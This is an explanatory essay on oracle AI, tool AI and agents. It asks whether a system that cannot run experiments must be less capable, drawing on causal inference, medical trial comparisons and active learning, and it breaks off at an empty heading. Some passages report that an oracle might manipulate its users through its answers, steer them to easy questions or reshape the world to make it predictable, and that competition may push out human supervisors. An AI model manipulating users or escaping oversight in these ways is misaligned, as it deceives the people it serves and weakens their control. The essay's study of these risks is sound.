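# Oracle AI and the argument that a system which cannot run experiments is less capable

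## What an oracle AI is and what the argument against it says

An oracle AI answers questions or makes predictions and takes no other action in the world. Researchers who worry about very capable AI have discussed the idea for some twenty years, because it seems to offer the knowledge of a superhuman machine without giving the machine control of anything. Many of the doubts about it concern safety, such as whether people could trust the answers, but another concerns ability. Scientists find things out by running experiments, and an oracle runs none, so on this view it will discover less than a system that can act. Some critics add that the skills that make a system good at finding things out also make it dangerous. If both claims are right, nobody can build an AI that is harmless because it only answers questions and also as capable as an AI can be.

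### Oracles, tools and agents

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI "that does not act in the world except by answering questions". For example, a traffic forecaster can serve as an oracle for a traveller who has to reach the airport by six. She asks how long the ring road will take at five o'clock and reads the answer, fifty minutes.

Tool AI is a related idea. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who described it in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012). A tool AI computes and displays options and leaves every action to people. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by things like distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. The traveller can follow the route, change the settings or ignore the suggestion.

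An agent is an AI that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. A self-driving taxi is an agent because, when a passenger asks to go to the airport, it chooses the turns and makes them.

Karnofsky reduced the difference between tool and agent to two lines of instructions, which a reader reposted with the rest of the passage as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Both systems first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool then displays A, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, while the agent carries A out. Karnofsky reasoned that programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation, which he thought was possible with nearly all modern software. The instructions don't specify where D came from or whether a different D would have led to a better A, and the argument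 from experiments starts with these questions.

Oracles and tools overlap a good deal, since a tool is close to an oracle that answers one kind of question (which action would score best?), but Karnofsky wanted to keep them apart. The discussions of oracles he had seen described an agent locked in a box, with a utility function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is) that it works to maximise while its owners try to contain it. His tool had no such function, so he thought it would have no reason to trick anyone. Some later work does treat oracles as agents of this kind. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) describe the oracle as an agent whose designers have removed every action except answering, and they expect that most such oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through the answers. A definition based only on outputs covers machines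 with or without goals, as long as they only give answers.

An experiment, or intervention, means setting some part of the world to a chosen value and recording what follows. For example, a chemist might add a compound to half of her cell cultures and plain solvent to the other half. If she instead reads hospital files to see how patients who happened to take the compound fared, she has observational data, meaning records of what happened without the learner intervening.

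### How the proposal developed

Nick Bostrom suggested the name "Oracle AI", according to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI*. In *Re: Passive AI*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (2005), a philosopher at Oxford, sketched an order for such a system, which was to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using certain circuits and certain sources of information, and print it on ten pages. He thought this goal might be easier to specify than the goal of remaking the world as humanity would wish. The owners could then ask for advice on building more ambitious AI, or for drugs to cure cancer. He had no settled opinion on whether this was the best course. His order does not mention experiments, so the system would have to find a cancer drug using what the permitted sources already contained.

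Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, which worked on giving advanced AI goals compatible with human welfare, was less hopeful. People who proposed oracles often told him that a machine which only answered questions would need no goals. Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *Dreams of Friendliness* that it would need them to decide how to think. It would have to plan how to acquire knowledge, extract what mattered from its inputs and pick one answer out of all possible answers. He argued that a process powerful enough to do that well is hazardous whatever channel its output goes through. He claimed that building an oracle which behaved as its designers pictured would raise most of the problems they hoped to avoid, not that building one was impossible.

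Karnofsky's tool AI was partly an answer to this. He had worked out the idea in a 2011 conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the Singularity Institute, and they published the conversation as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. The following year, he made the idea one of his objections when GiveWell assessed the institute. He wrote that a general AI in tool mode could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than the same AI in agent mode. He also considered tool mode the natural default, given how most software works.

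Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, renamed the proposal a "planning Oracle" and made four points. First, he argued that building one would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent, because the two would be similar inside. Second, "show the user a plan" sounds simple in English but involves a hard mathematical problem, since a program that selects explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs is already optimising something about the user. Third, most of the field's leading figures had not seen Tool AI as the obvious solution, so the institute had not been negligent in passing over it. Fourth, judging such designs was work for full-time specialists.

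Yudkowsky's reply says that computer scientists needed about thirty years to write a program that solves any position of a Rubik's cube in at most twenty moves, and that they did it by inventing new algorithms. An oracle that outdid humanity at such problems would therefore have to be able to do original research and write its own code. The reply also imagines an oracle that names a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein would cure cancer. People might be unable to confirm by their own reasoning that the protein folds as predicted. None of the reply's four points depends on the oracle being unable to run experiments.

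Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the pseudonymous essayist Gwern's summary in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom saw advantages in oracles. They are easy to confine, and for some problems people can easily check an answer that was hard to find. But an oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or make the world simpler to predict. A malicious owner can also misuse an oracle that stays confined and works as intended.

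Gwern's essay shifts the debate to whether a system that cannot act would be any good. Gwern's first argument is economic: people slow systems down. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can at most double the overall speed, and competitors will be tempted to remove the supervisor. The second argument is that agents will also be better at inference, which is what tools are for, because the methods by which a system learns to act can also be used to choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and what new data to collect. Gwern also turns Karnofsky's example of Google Maps against him. Drivers who follow the routes it displays change the traffic, so even a program that only displays information affects what it describes.

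The most developed recent proposal for a passive system is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One component generates theories to explain observed data, and another answers questions with probabilities. The system pursues no goals in the world. Bengio and colleagues want to use it to help human scientists, to check AI agents' proposed actions before the agents carry them out, and to assist research into safer and more capable AI.

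### The argument in five steps

Put as briefly as possible, the case against oracles runs like this:

1. Discovery needs experiments.
2. An oracle cannot run experiments.
3. So an oracle is worse at discovery than a system that can run them.
4. The abilities that make a system good at experimenting are the abilities that make it dangerous.
5. So no AI is both safely passive and fully capable.

Premise 3 is inferred from premises 1 and 2, and premise 5 from premises 3 and 4. A reader can accept the claim about ability in the first three premises and still reject the claim about danger. Some people have also accepted the claim about danger without caring much about experiments.

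Gwern argues mainly for premises 1 to 3. His version of premise 1 covers more than laboratory experiments, since he counts any choice that a learner makes about its data or its own computation as an action. He holds that every sufficiently hard problem becomes a problem for reinforcement learning (RL), which means training a system by rewarding the outcomes of its own actions. For premise 3 he adds a short proof that an agent with enough data to learn when to hold back can never do worse than a tool, because it can always imitate the tool by declining to act. He leans towards premise 4 in one passage. Bostrom had observed that dangerously creative plans appear once a program's cognitive abilities are high enough, and Gwern turns this around to argue that anyone who wants abilities that high must allow the creativity. He does not need premise 5, because he concludes that even if safe tools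 exist, their users would lose to the users of agents.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay contains an early form of premise 4. He listed planning "its acquisition of knowledge" among the reasons an oracle needs goals, and he feared the strength of that planning. He reached this conclusion without premises 1 to 3. He thought an oracle could be very capable, and he saw that capability as the problem.

Karnofsky rejected premise 5 outright, as the phrase about usefulness and safety shows. Bengio and colleagues reject both 4 and 5. They think the danger comes from combining great capability with agency, and that understanding the world is safer in itself than acting on it. They even claim that a Scientist AI would become safer as well as more accurate with more computing power, which is close to the opposite of premise 4. They accept that experiments are important, but claim that a system can work out which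 experiment to run from its probabilities alone, so discovery does not require agents trained by RL.

A newer consideration in favor of premise 3 concerns the supply of training data. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report by Google DeepMind researchers on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider what happens if developers run out of high-quality data. They think systems may make up the shortage by interacting with simulations and the real world to generate their own data. An oracle that never interacts with anything could not generate data this way.

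### What "cannot run experiments" can mean

The wording of premise 2 fits quite different situations, as Karnofsky had already shown in 2012, although it looks like the safest of the five premises because it seems to follow from the definition of an oracle. Some people had objected that a tool might have to gather data before it could score its options, and that gathering data is what agents do. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data set as fixed, though perhaps it could also have a small, safe, predetermined set of ways to fetch more, such as Google queries. If further data would help, the tool could display what it suggests collecting and why. Once people had reviewed many such suggestions and found some steps of the review unnecessary, they could let the program skip those steps.

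Four arrangements need separate names. A company looking for a drug against a parasite might have records of whether each of many thousands of compounds killed the parasite in a dish and whether it damaged liver cells.

The simplest arrangement is a *fixed-data predictor*, a system that developers train on a given dataset and that neither requests nor receives new data. The company trains it on the records and then enters the structure of an untested compound. The system outputs a probability, say 0.8, that the compound kills the parasite. Gwern describes a classifier of this sort, with doctors running the medical trials on its candidates. As long as the trial results never go back into the system, even a hundred failures leave its predictions unchanged. Premises 1 to 3 apply fully here. Premise 4 does not describe this system, because it runs no experiments, but the premise is relevant as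 a warning about what the company would take on if it tried to fix the weakness. In the terms of premise 5, this AI is safely passive and not fully capable.

An *adviser* is a predictor that also proposes experiments, which people decide on and carry out. Alongside its probabilities, it now reports that its predictions are least certain for one odd family of compounds, and that testing a particular member would resolve the most uncertainty. The chemists may agree, or they may object that the compound is explosive and choose another. They run the test and enter the result, which the adviser uses in its next predictions. Bengio and colleagues have something like this in mind for Scientist AI in research. Premise 1 still applies. Premise 2 is true of the adviser alone, but people do run the experiments, so premise 3 now follows only with the further claim that relying on people makes the experiments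 slower or worse. Premise 4 applies if proposing good experiments already requires the dangerous abilities, as Yudkowsky's remark about planning the acquisition of knowledge would suggest.

If software replaces the chemists, the result can be a *scaffolded predictor*, which is a predictor called by separate, explicit software that runs the experiments and returns the results. The company's engineers write a short program that they can read line by line. It calls the predictor on every untested compound, sends the compound with the most informative expected result to a laboratory robot, adds the robot's measurement to the records, and starts again. The predictor still only produces numbers. Premise 2 is true of the predictor but false of the predictor, program and robot together, so premise 2 gives no reason to apply premise 3 to the combination. How premises 4 and 5 apply depends on which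 parts count as the system. The combination chooses actions to bring about an outcome, which is better knowledge of which compounds work. Someone who counts it as an agent will say that premise 4 covers it and that nobody has produced a counterexample to premise 5. Someone who looks only at the predictor will say that a passive system is doing the difficult part.

Last, an *experimenting agent* runs its own experiments, and its developers train it on the results of its actions. The company gives it control of the robot and rewards it for every compound that later passes a test on animals. Premises 2 and 3 do not apply to it, except that premise 3 is the claim that an oracle is worse than this kind of agent. Premise 4 applies to it directly.

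This agent may be hard to tell from the scaffolded predictor from the outside, since either could run the robot all night without a chemist, but the two are trained differently. The company scores the scaffolded predictor on how well its probabilities match the measurements, and the rule for choosing the next compound stays in a separate program that the engineers wrote and can change. The agent learns its rule for choosing from rewards, so it will tend towards whatever choices led to more reward in the past, including any that its developers did not foresee.

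## What observation alone cannot establish about causes

Premise 1, that discovery needs experiments, is false if it covers every discovery. Astronomers have learned what stars contain without altering any of them. A more defensible version is that some questions about what causes what cannot be answered from observational data alone, however much data there is and however clever the analyst. Computer scientists have proved a result of this kind. It would limit a superhuman oracle as much as a student, because two worlds with different causes can produce exactly the same records.

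### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, sorts questions about causes into three levels. The first, association, concerns what one fact reveals about another. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), his example is that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, which a shop can work out from its receipts. The second, intervention, concerns what would happen if somebody changed something, such as whether floss sales would fall if the shop doubled the price of toothpaste. Receipts from weeks when toothpaste was expensive might mislead, since the shop may have raised the price because demand was high. The third, counterfactuals, concerns how a past case would have gone if something had been different, such as whether yesterday's customer would still have bought floss if toothpaste had cost twice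 as much.

Pearl's notation distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the probability that Y is 1 among cases where X happened to be 1. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the probability that Y is 1 when someone sets X to 1, whatever X would otherwise have been.

Correlation and causal effect can point in opposite directions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary disease to which a quarter of the population is naturally resistant. A drug saves every resistant patient and kills all the others. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Nearly all resistant people have high blood pressure, nobody else does, and doctors prescribe the drug mostly to people with high blood pressure. In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, against 32%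 of those who did not. But only 25% of patients would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would survive if no one did. The drug looks good in the records because doctors gave it mostly to resistant patients.

Even a system that can run experiments faces questions that its experiments don't settle. One counterfactual question about the same population is what fraction of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug. In this model the answer is about 2%, but nobody could measure that directly, because a patient who has died untreated cannot then take the drug.

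### Two variables and three explanations

A smaller example shows why more data would not help. Suppose the company looking for a drug against a parasite has records on one of the parasite's enzymes. X is 1 if the enzyme has shut down, and Y is 1 if the parasite is dead. X and Y are each 1 in half the records, and they agree in 90% of them. The company wants to know whether a drug that blocks the enzyme would kill the parasite.

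Suppose each record shows whether a parasite's enzyme is shut down (X) and whether the parasite is dead (Y). Perhaps losing the enzyme kills the parasite (X causes Y), or perhaps death shuts down the enzyme (Y causes X). Or half of the dishes may contain unrecorded acid (Z), which always shuts down the enzyme and separately kills nine parasites in ten, while one in ten dies without acid. All three explanations produce the same records, with both X and Y in 45% of cases, neither in 45%, X alone in 5%, and Y alone in 5%. Each record is equally probable under all three explanations, so even a billion records would not change their relative odds.

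The explanations come apart once a chemist sets one of the variables:

| Explanation | Chance that Y = 1 after setting X to 1 | Chance that X = 1 after setting Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A hidden Z causes both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the chemists block the enzyme in ten parasites and count the deaths. They should expect nine if X causes Y and five otherwise. By Bayes' rule, each death multiplies the odds that X causes Y by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each survival multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If the chemists began with even odds, nine deaths would make the odds about 40 to 1 in favour, eight about 4 to 1 in favour, and seven about 2 to 1 against. Their best rule is therefore to accept that X causes Y if at least eight parasites die. With this rule, they would miss a real effect 7.0% of the time and report a false one 5.5% of the time. With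 twenty parasites and a threshold of fifteen deaths, these error rates fall to 1.1% and 2.1%.

These trials would not show whether the enzyme shuts down because the parasite dies or because of the acid. To find out, the chemists would have to kill parasites with some method that does not itself affect the enzyme, then check whether the enzyme had shut down. Better observation would help a little. If the records showed that the enzyme always shut down before the parasite died, the chemists could rule out death as the cause, but the acid would still be a possible cause.

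### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this gap is general. They describe part of the world with a *structural causal model*. The model has unobserved background variables, which vary at random, and a function for each observed variable that computes its value from the background variables and other observed variables. The intervention do(X = 1) replaces the function for X with the constant 1 and leaves the other functions unchanged. Anyone who knew the whole model could answer any question at any of Pearl's levels. Scientists usually have only data that the model produced, so they need to know whether data from one level determine the answers at the next.

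The causal hierarchy runs from observation to intervention to counterfactuals, and the answers at one level almost never determine all the answers at a higher one. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, if someone drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability that a lower level would fix all the answers at a higher level is zero. Exceptions exist between interventions and counterfactuals, for example where Y copies X with no randomness. There are no exceptions between observation and intervention, because for every model there is another that produces identical observational data but implies a different answer to some question about interventions.

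When the observed variables are correlated, Bareinboim and colleagues build the second model as in the acid example. Every observed variable depends only on a single hidden variable, so setting one observed variable never affects another.

Records that show no correlation can also fit more than one causal model. Suppose half of the patients who take a treatment recover, and so do half of those who don't. The treatment may be useless, or a quarter of all patients may be people who would recover only with the treatment but, for whatever reason, never take it. In the second case, giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. An oracle that read only these records could not tell which case was true.

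Bareinboim and colleagues argue that a reasoner that can only represent questions at one level cannot reach the next with more computation or more data. On their account, even a system intelligent enough to notice patterns that people miss would face this limit. Their result is therefore the best support for premise 1.

Still, the result guarantees only that some question about interventions stays open, not that the question a particular scientist cares about does. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), which restates the result, notes that researchers usually get past the barrier by assuming that some of the possible models are false. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that answering a question at one level takes *knowledge* at that level or higher. The reasoner need not have run the experiment that produced that knowledge.

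### How many experiments it takes

The number of experiments matters for the argument against oracles, because an oracle could more easily ask people to run ten experiments than ten million. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) works out how many it takes to find a complete causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences.

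In an experiment, a scientist randomizes some variables, setting them by something like a coin toss, and observes the others. In a causal diagram, randomizing a variable removes every arrow that points into it. So if she randomizes gene A and not gene B, she learns whether A influences B. If she randomizes neither, she learns only whether an arrow connects them, and if she randomizes both, she learns nothing about the pair.

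Suppose a researcher wants to learn which of eight genes affect which others. She first randomizes genes 1 to 4 together, then genes 1, 2, 5 and 6, then genes 1, 3, 5 and 7. For every pair of genes, at least one of these experiments randomizes exactly one member of the pair. But randomizing gene 1 every time hides any effect the other genes have on it, so in a fourth round she only observes. If she could randomize only one gene at a time, she might need seven rounds.

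In the worst case, identifying the causal relations among N variables takes about log₂(N) + 1 experiments if the scientist can randomize any number of variables at once, and N − 1 if she must randomize one at a time. For 64 variables, that means 7 and 63 experiments, or 19 if she can randomize up to eight at once. For a thousand variables, it means 10 and 999. The worst case is a graph in which every pair of variables has an arrow. With fewer arrows, a scientist who chose each experiment for its expected information gain (the average reduction in uncertainty she predicts from it) could often stop sooner, although Eberhardt and colleagues note that no such adaptive strategy improves on N − 1 in the worst case.

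These numbers rest on generous assumptions. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes like the acid, no feedback loops and no biased samples. They also assume that each experiment reveals exactly which variables are independent, whereas the chemists had error rates of several per cent with ten real parasites. A real laboratory would need many measurements within each experiment and probably more experiments. Even so, a system that needs some experiments does not necessarily need a vast number.

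### What can take the place of an experiment

Researchers often learn about causes without intervening, by adding assumptions to observational data. The commonest method is to adjust for *confounders*, factors that influence both who gets a treatment and how they fare. The analyst compares treated and untreated people within each group that shares a value z of the confounder, and then averages over the groups according to their size in the whole population. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) gives the formula for a treatment x, in which Σ means adding up over the values of z:

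P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

This formula would have corrected the mistake of anyone misled by the invented drug. About 24% of that population has high blood pressure. Among people who took the drug, everyone with high blood pressure survived, but only 1.6% of those with normal blood pressure did. Weighting the two survival rates by the sizes of the groups gives 25%, the same rate the health official would find by treating everyone. The same calculation for people who did not take the drug gives the correct 40%. An analyst who knew that doctors chose patients by blood pressure, and by nothing else connected with survival, could therefore have found the answer in the records. If doctors had also favoured patients who looked strong, and had not written this down, the formula would have given a wrong answer and nothing in the records would have revealed the error.

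Observation can sometimes reveal which way a causal arrow points too. Suppose heat and poison each kill parasites independently. Across all the dishes, heat and poison are uncorrelated. Among dead parasites, though, those that were not heated are more likely to have been poisoned, so the two are correlated within this group. If there are no hidden causes, this pattern shows that the arrows run from heat and poison to death. The example with X and Y is harder than most real problems in this respect because it has no third variable.

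In parts of physics, chemistry and molecular biology, scientists know the underlying mechanisms. An oracle given the laws of motion can calculate where a spacecraft would go if someone fired its engine for the first time.

In a *natural experiment*, chance or an outside decision assigns people to groups, as an experimenter would. During the Vietnam War, for example, the United States drafted men by a lottery on their birth dates. Since a man's birth date has little to do with his health or education, a researcher can estimate how military service affected later life by comparing men whose dates were called with men whose dates were not. She still has to assume that the lottery affected their lives only through military service. She is also limited to questions for which a suitable event happened to occur, because she can't arrange one after the fact.

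Finally, a dataset may contain the results of other people's interventions. The drug company's original records of which compounds killed the parasite in a dish are an example, because chemists put each compound there. These records count as observational data for a fixed-data predictor, since the predictor set nothing, but they carry information about P(Y | do(X)). In Pearl's scheme, the distinction between observation and intervention depends on how X got its value, regardless of who later reads the record. Bareinboim and colleagues list supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) under association and reinforcement learning under intervention, but a system trained by supervised learning on records of randomized trials can learn the effects of the treatments tested. This may help explain why language models trained on published research can forecast the results of some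 experiments.

The theorem therefore implies that a predictor limited to fixed data is weakest when nobody has tried the intervention, no known mechanism covers the case, and the records omit important confounders. How often real problems meet these conditions is an empirical question.

### How observational estimates compare with trials

The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have often studied the same treatment with and without randomization. A randomized trial is a practical way to carry out the intervention that Pearl's do-operator represents. Researchers assign the treatment at random, so no patient trait, recorded or unrecorded, can influence who gets it.

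The best-known disagreement between observational studies and randomized trials concerns hormone replacement therapy. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a 1998 meta-analysis of observational studies in which women who took oestrogen and progestin together had 0.66 times the risk of coronary heart disease of women who took no hormones. The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, then randomly assigned 16,608 women to the combined hormones or a placebo. Its report, *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002), gives the rate of coronary heart disease in the hormone group as 1.29 times the rate in the placebo group (hazard ratio, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63). After an average of 5.2 years, the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping it because the harms, including breast cancer, outweighed the benefits.

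Confounding is one possible explanation, since women who sought out hormones may have already been healthier or richer. Timing is another, since many women in the trial started hormones long after menopause, later than the typical user in the observational studies. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* reports that the relative risk of heart disease in the trial was 0.89 for women within ten years of menopause, 1.22 for those ten to nineteen years past it, and 1.71 for those more than twenty years past it. If timing accounts for much of the gap, the observational studies were less wrong about the women they followed than about women in general.

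Some later comparisons support this milder reading. Prentice (2008), in *DATA ANALYSIS METHODS AND THE RELIABILITY OF ANALYTIC EPIDEMIOLOGIC RESEARCH*, reviewed publications comparing trial and observational results on the combined hormones, and found that both kinds of study show an early rise in heart disease and a later rise in breast cancer. But *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* puts the benefit near menopause at 11%, well below a third. An oracle that had read everything available in 1998 would have had good reason to predict that hormones protect the heart, and it would have been wrong about the average woman in the trial.

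One way to remove differences in timing and population is to make the randomized and observational comparisons within a single trial. *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* (Bolland, Grey and colleagues, 2015) did this with data from another part of the Women's Health Initiative. In that trial, researchers randomly assigned 36,282 women to take calcium and vitamin D or a placebo. Many of the women also took their own supplements, so Bolland and colleagues could compare women by their assigned treatment, then compare those in the placebo group by the supplements they chose to take. They counted the two results as agreeing if the hazard ratios differed by no more than 0.15.

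The randomized and observational comparisons agreed for five of eight outcomes, including death and fractures. For heart attacks, the randomized comparison gave a hazard ratio of 1.20, while the observational comparison gave 0.97 before any adjustment. Bolland and colleagues then matched supplement users to similar non-users on 52 variables, which a statistical procedure had selected from 478. Even with this many measurements, matching moved the estimate further from the trial result, to 0.90. The confidence intervals overlap, however, so chance may account for part of the difference.

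Much of the more encouraging evidence comes from *target trial emulation*. Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, propose that analysts of large databases should try to imitate the randomized trial that would answer their question. The analyst writes down who could enter that trial, which treatments it would compare and when follow-up would begin, then looks for people in the database who fit. This prevents mistakes such as crediting a drug with the months patients had to survive before they could receive it.

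A project called RCT-DUPLICATE tried to reproduce the results of 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. Wang and Schneeweiss published the findings in 2023 in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. For each trial, the team registered a protocol before looking at outcomes and matched patients on more than a hundred characteristics. The correlation between the database estimates and the trial results was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the data allowed the team to imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The team separated close from loose imitations after the fact, so the size of this difference deserves some caution. They had also picked trials that looked feasible to imitate.

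The hazard ratios for individual trials show how much adjustment can do and where it fails:

| Trial | Database before adjustment | Database after adjustment | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| EMPA-REG (diabetes) | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| CAROLINA (diabetes) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| PRONOUNCE (prostate cancer) | 1.70 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| PARADIGM-HF (heart failure) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
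| IMPACT (chronic lung disease) | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

In LEADER, the raw records made the drug look about three times as beneficial as it was, and matching removed most of the error. In IMPACT, the adjusted records suggested harm, but the trial found a benefit.

A broader review gives a lower figure. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, gathered 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, nearly all of them about drugs. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs with close emulation. On average, the emulations erred about equally in both directions, so their errors were more scatter than bias. Agreement tended to be worse when a treatment took a long time to work, when the database recorded the outcome poorly, or when the patients differed from those in the trial. In two studies that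 used records of American military veterans, 98.8% of the patients were men, against 66% in the trials.

In advertising, the reasons for treatment can be hard to reconstruct. Facebook's software, for example, decides who sees an advertisement by complex and changing rules. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 large randomized experiments at the company to test whether two standard methods could recover the experimental results from the data that such platforms usually log. Both methods had large errors. Their estimates of the median lift, the percentage by which an advertisement increases an outcome, also differed. For outcomes at three stages on the way to a purchase, one method estimated it at 83%, 58% and 24%, and the other at 173%, 176% and 64%. Even a platform with this many records may not log enough about why one user saw the advertisement and another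 did not.

Even the medical comparisons probably overstate what an oracle could learn from observation. In the 2026 review, every emulation came after the trial it imitated was published, so the analysts could have known the result, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Hemkens and colleagues of observational studies that appeared before the matching trials. Those studies markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment, although the analysis covered only 16 comparisons. RCT-DUPLICATE predicted the results of two trials, CAROLINA and PRONOUNCE, before they were public, and both predictions came close. But the PRONOUNCE result was so imprecise (confidence interval 0.59 to 2.79) that almost any reasonable prediction would have agreed with it. CAROLINA is therefore the only informative success of the two, and it compared treatments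 for a common disease that insurance records describe well. An oracle asked about a new drug would have no such records for it, because no patient would have taken it yet.

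## How much a learner gains by choosing its own data

In many cases the records an oracle needs already exist, or would exist if it waited. Premise 1 then becomes the weaker claim that an oracle could eventually answer the question from passive data, but a learner that chooses its data would get the answer sooner. How much sooner depends on the question. Computer scientists have proved that choosing data can cut the number of examples needed from a thousand to ten in some problems, but barely reduces it in others.

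In *active learning*, the learner chooses which data points to obtain, usually one at a time and based on the answers so far, whereas in passive learning it receives examples at random. The standard illustration is the search for a cut-off on a line, which *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) also uses.

### Finding a cut-off

Suppose the drug company wants to find the lowest concentration of a new drug that kills the parasite, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every concentration above some cut-off kills the parasite, and none below it does. The chemists want to locate the cut-off to within 0.001.

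If the chemists rely on tests that other laboratories ran at random concentrations, they can only tell that the cut-off lies between the highest concentration that failed and the lowest that worked. After 1,000 random tests, this gap is about 0.002 wide on average. If the chemists guess its midpoint, they have about a 14% chance of missing the cut-off by more than 0.001. It takes about 1,500 tests to reduce that chance to 5%.

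The chemists need ten tests with binary search. They start at 0.5. If the parasite dies, the cut-off is lower and they try 0.25, and if it survives they try 0.75. Each result halves the range that could contain the cut-off, so after ten tests the range is 1/1,024 wide. Ten more tests would narrow it to about a millionth, a precision that would take roughly a million random tests.

In general, the number of examples a learner needs to bring its error down to ε grows in proportion to 1/ε if the examples are random, but only in proportion to log(1/ε) if the learner chooses them. The learner can choose from existing examples instead of creating its own, as Dasgupta explains in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*. Suppose a freezer holds 3,000 dishes, each treated at a known random concentration, and nobody has checked which parasites died. The chemists can order the dishes by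 concentration and run a binary search, checking about twelve. They need as many dishes as a passive learner would, but they have to check far fewer of them.

Random tests do badly because most of them land where the chemists already know the result. Once the chemists know the cut-off to within 0.01, 99 out of 100 random concentrations fall outside the remaining range. Gwern makes this point about machine learning in general in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. More examples of what a model already predicts well improve it very little, while one example from a region that nobody has sampled can improve it a lot.

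This saving comes from using each result to choose the next test. A chemist who chose evenly spaced concentrations in advance and tested them all on the same day would still need about 500. But waiting for each result can be slow. If each round takes a week, binary search takes ten weeks. The chemist could instead test nine evenly spaced concentrations in each round, cutting the remaining range to a tenth each time, and finish in three weeks with 27 tests. An adviser that waits for people to run its experiments could make up for much of the delay in the same way.

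### Where choosing saves little

Dasgupta also found very simple problems in which choosing hardly helps. Suppose the drug works only in a band of concentrations 0.001 wide, because weaker doses do nothing and stronger ones make the drug clump. The band could lie in any of 1,000 places that don't overlap, and each test that the parasite survives rules out only one of them. If the chemists test the places in order, they will find the band after about 500 tests on average, compared with about 1,000 if they pick concentrations at random. Choosing halves the number of tests, but that number still grows in proportion to 1/ε, and Dasgupta proved that no strategy can make it grow more slowly.

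A wide band is much easier to locate. If it covers a tenth of the scale, about ten random tests will hit it. The chemists can then find each edge by binary search with about ten more, or around thirty tests in total. Almost all the difficulty of the narrow band is therefore in getting the first success. If passive data, such as an old laboratory record, happened to show one parasite dying inside the narrow band, the chemists could skip that stage and find both edges to within 0.0001 with fewer than thirty chosen tests.

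A different kind of test can also help the learner. Dasgupta describes a problem of the same difficulty in which a few data points of a second type are mixed in with the rest, and each of these divides the remaining possibilities about evenly. For the drug, the equivalent would be a stain whose colour shows whether a dose is too weak or too strong, which would let the chemists locate the band with ten dishes. How much they gain from choosing their experiments therefore depends on which kinds of test exist.

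Hanneke (2012) later proved in *Activized Learning* that, with trivial exceptions, any passive method can be turned into an active one that needs fewer labelled examples once the required accuracy is high enough. The proof assumes there is no noise, so that some available rule classifies every case correctly. This is compatible with Dasgupta's result. The chemists need about 500 tests to find a band 0.001 wide, but after that they need only about two more each time they halve the error, while a passive learner has to double its data. However, the advantage may appear only at an accuracy higher than anyone needs.

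Most real data are noisy, so even the best available rule makes mistakes. Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* proves that choosing data still helps, for every class of rules. The main term in the number of labels needed is that of passive learning multiplied by a factor proportional to the best rule's error rate. If the best rule is wrong 5% of the time, a learner might need roughly a twentieth of the labels, up to a constant factor. If it is wrong 40% of the time, the saving may be slight. The saving is also weaker than that from binary search, because it stays at roughly the same factor however much accuracy the learner wants.

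### Learning how a machine works by testing it

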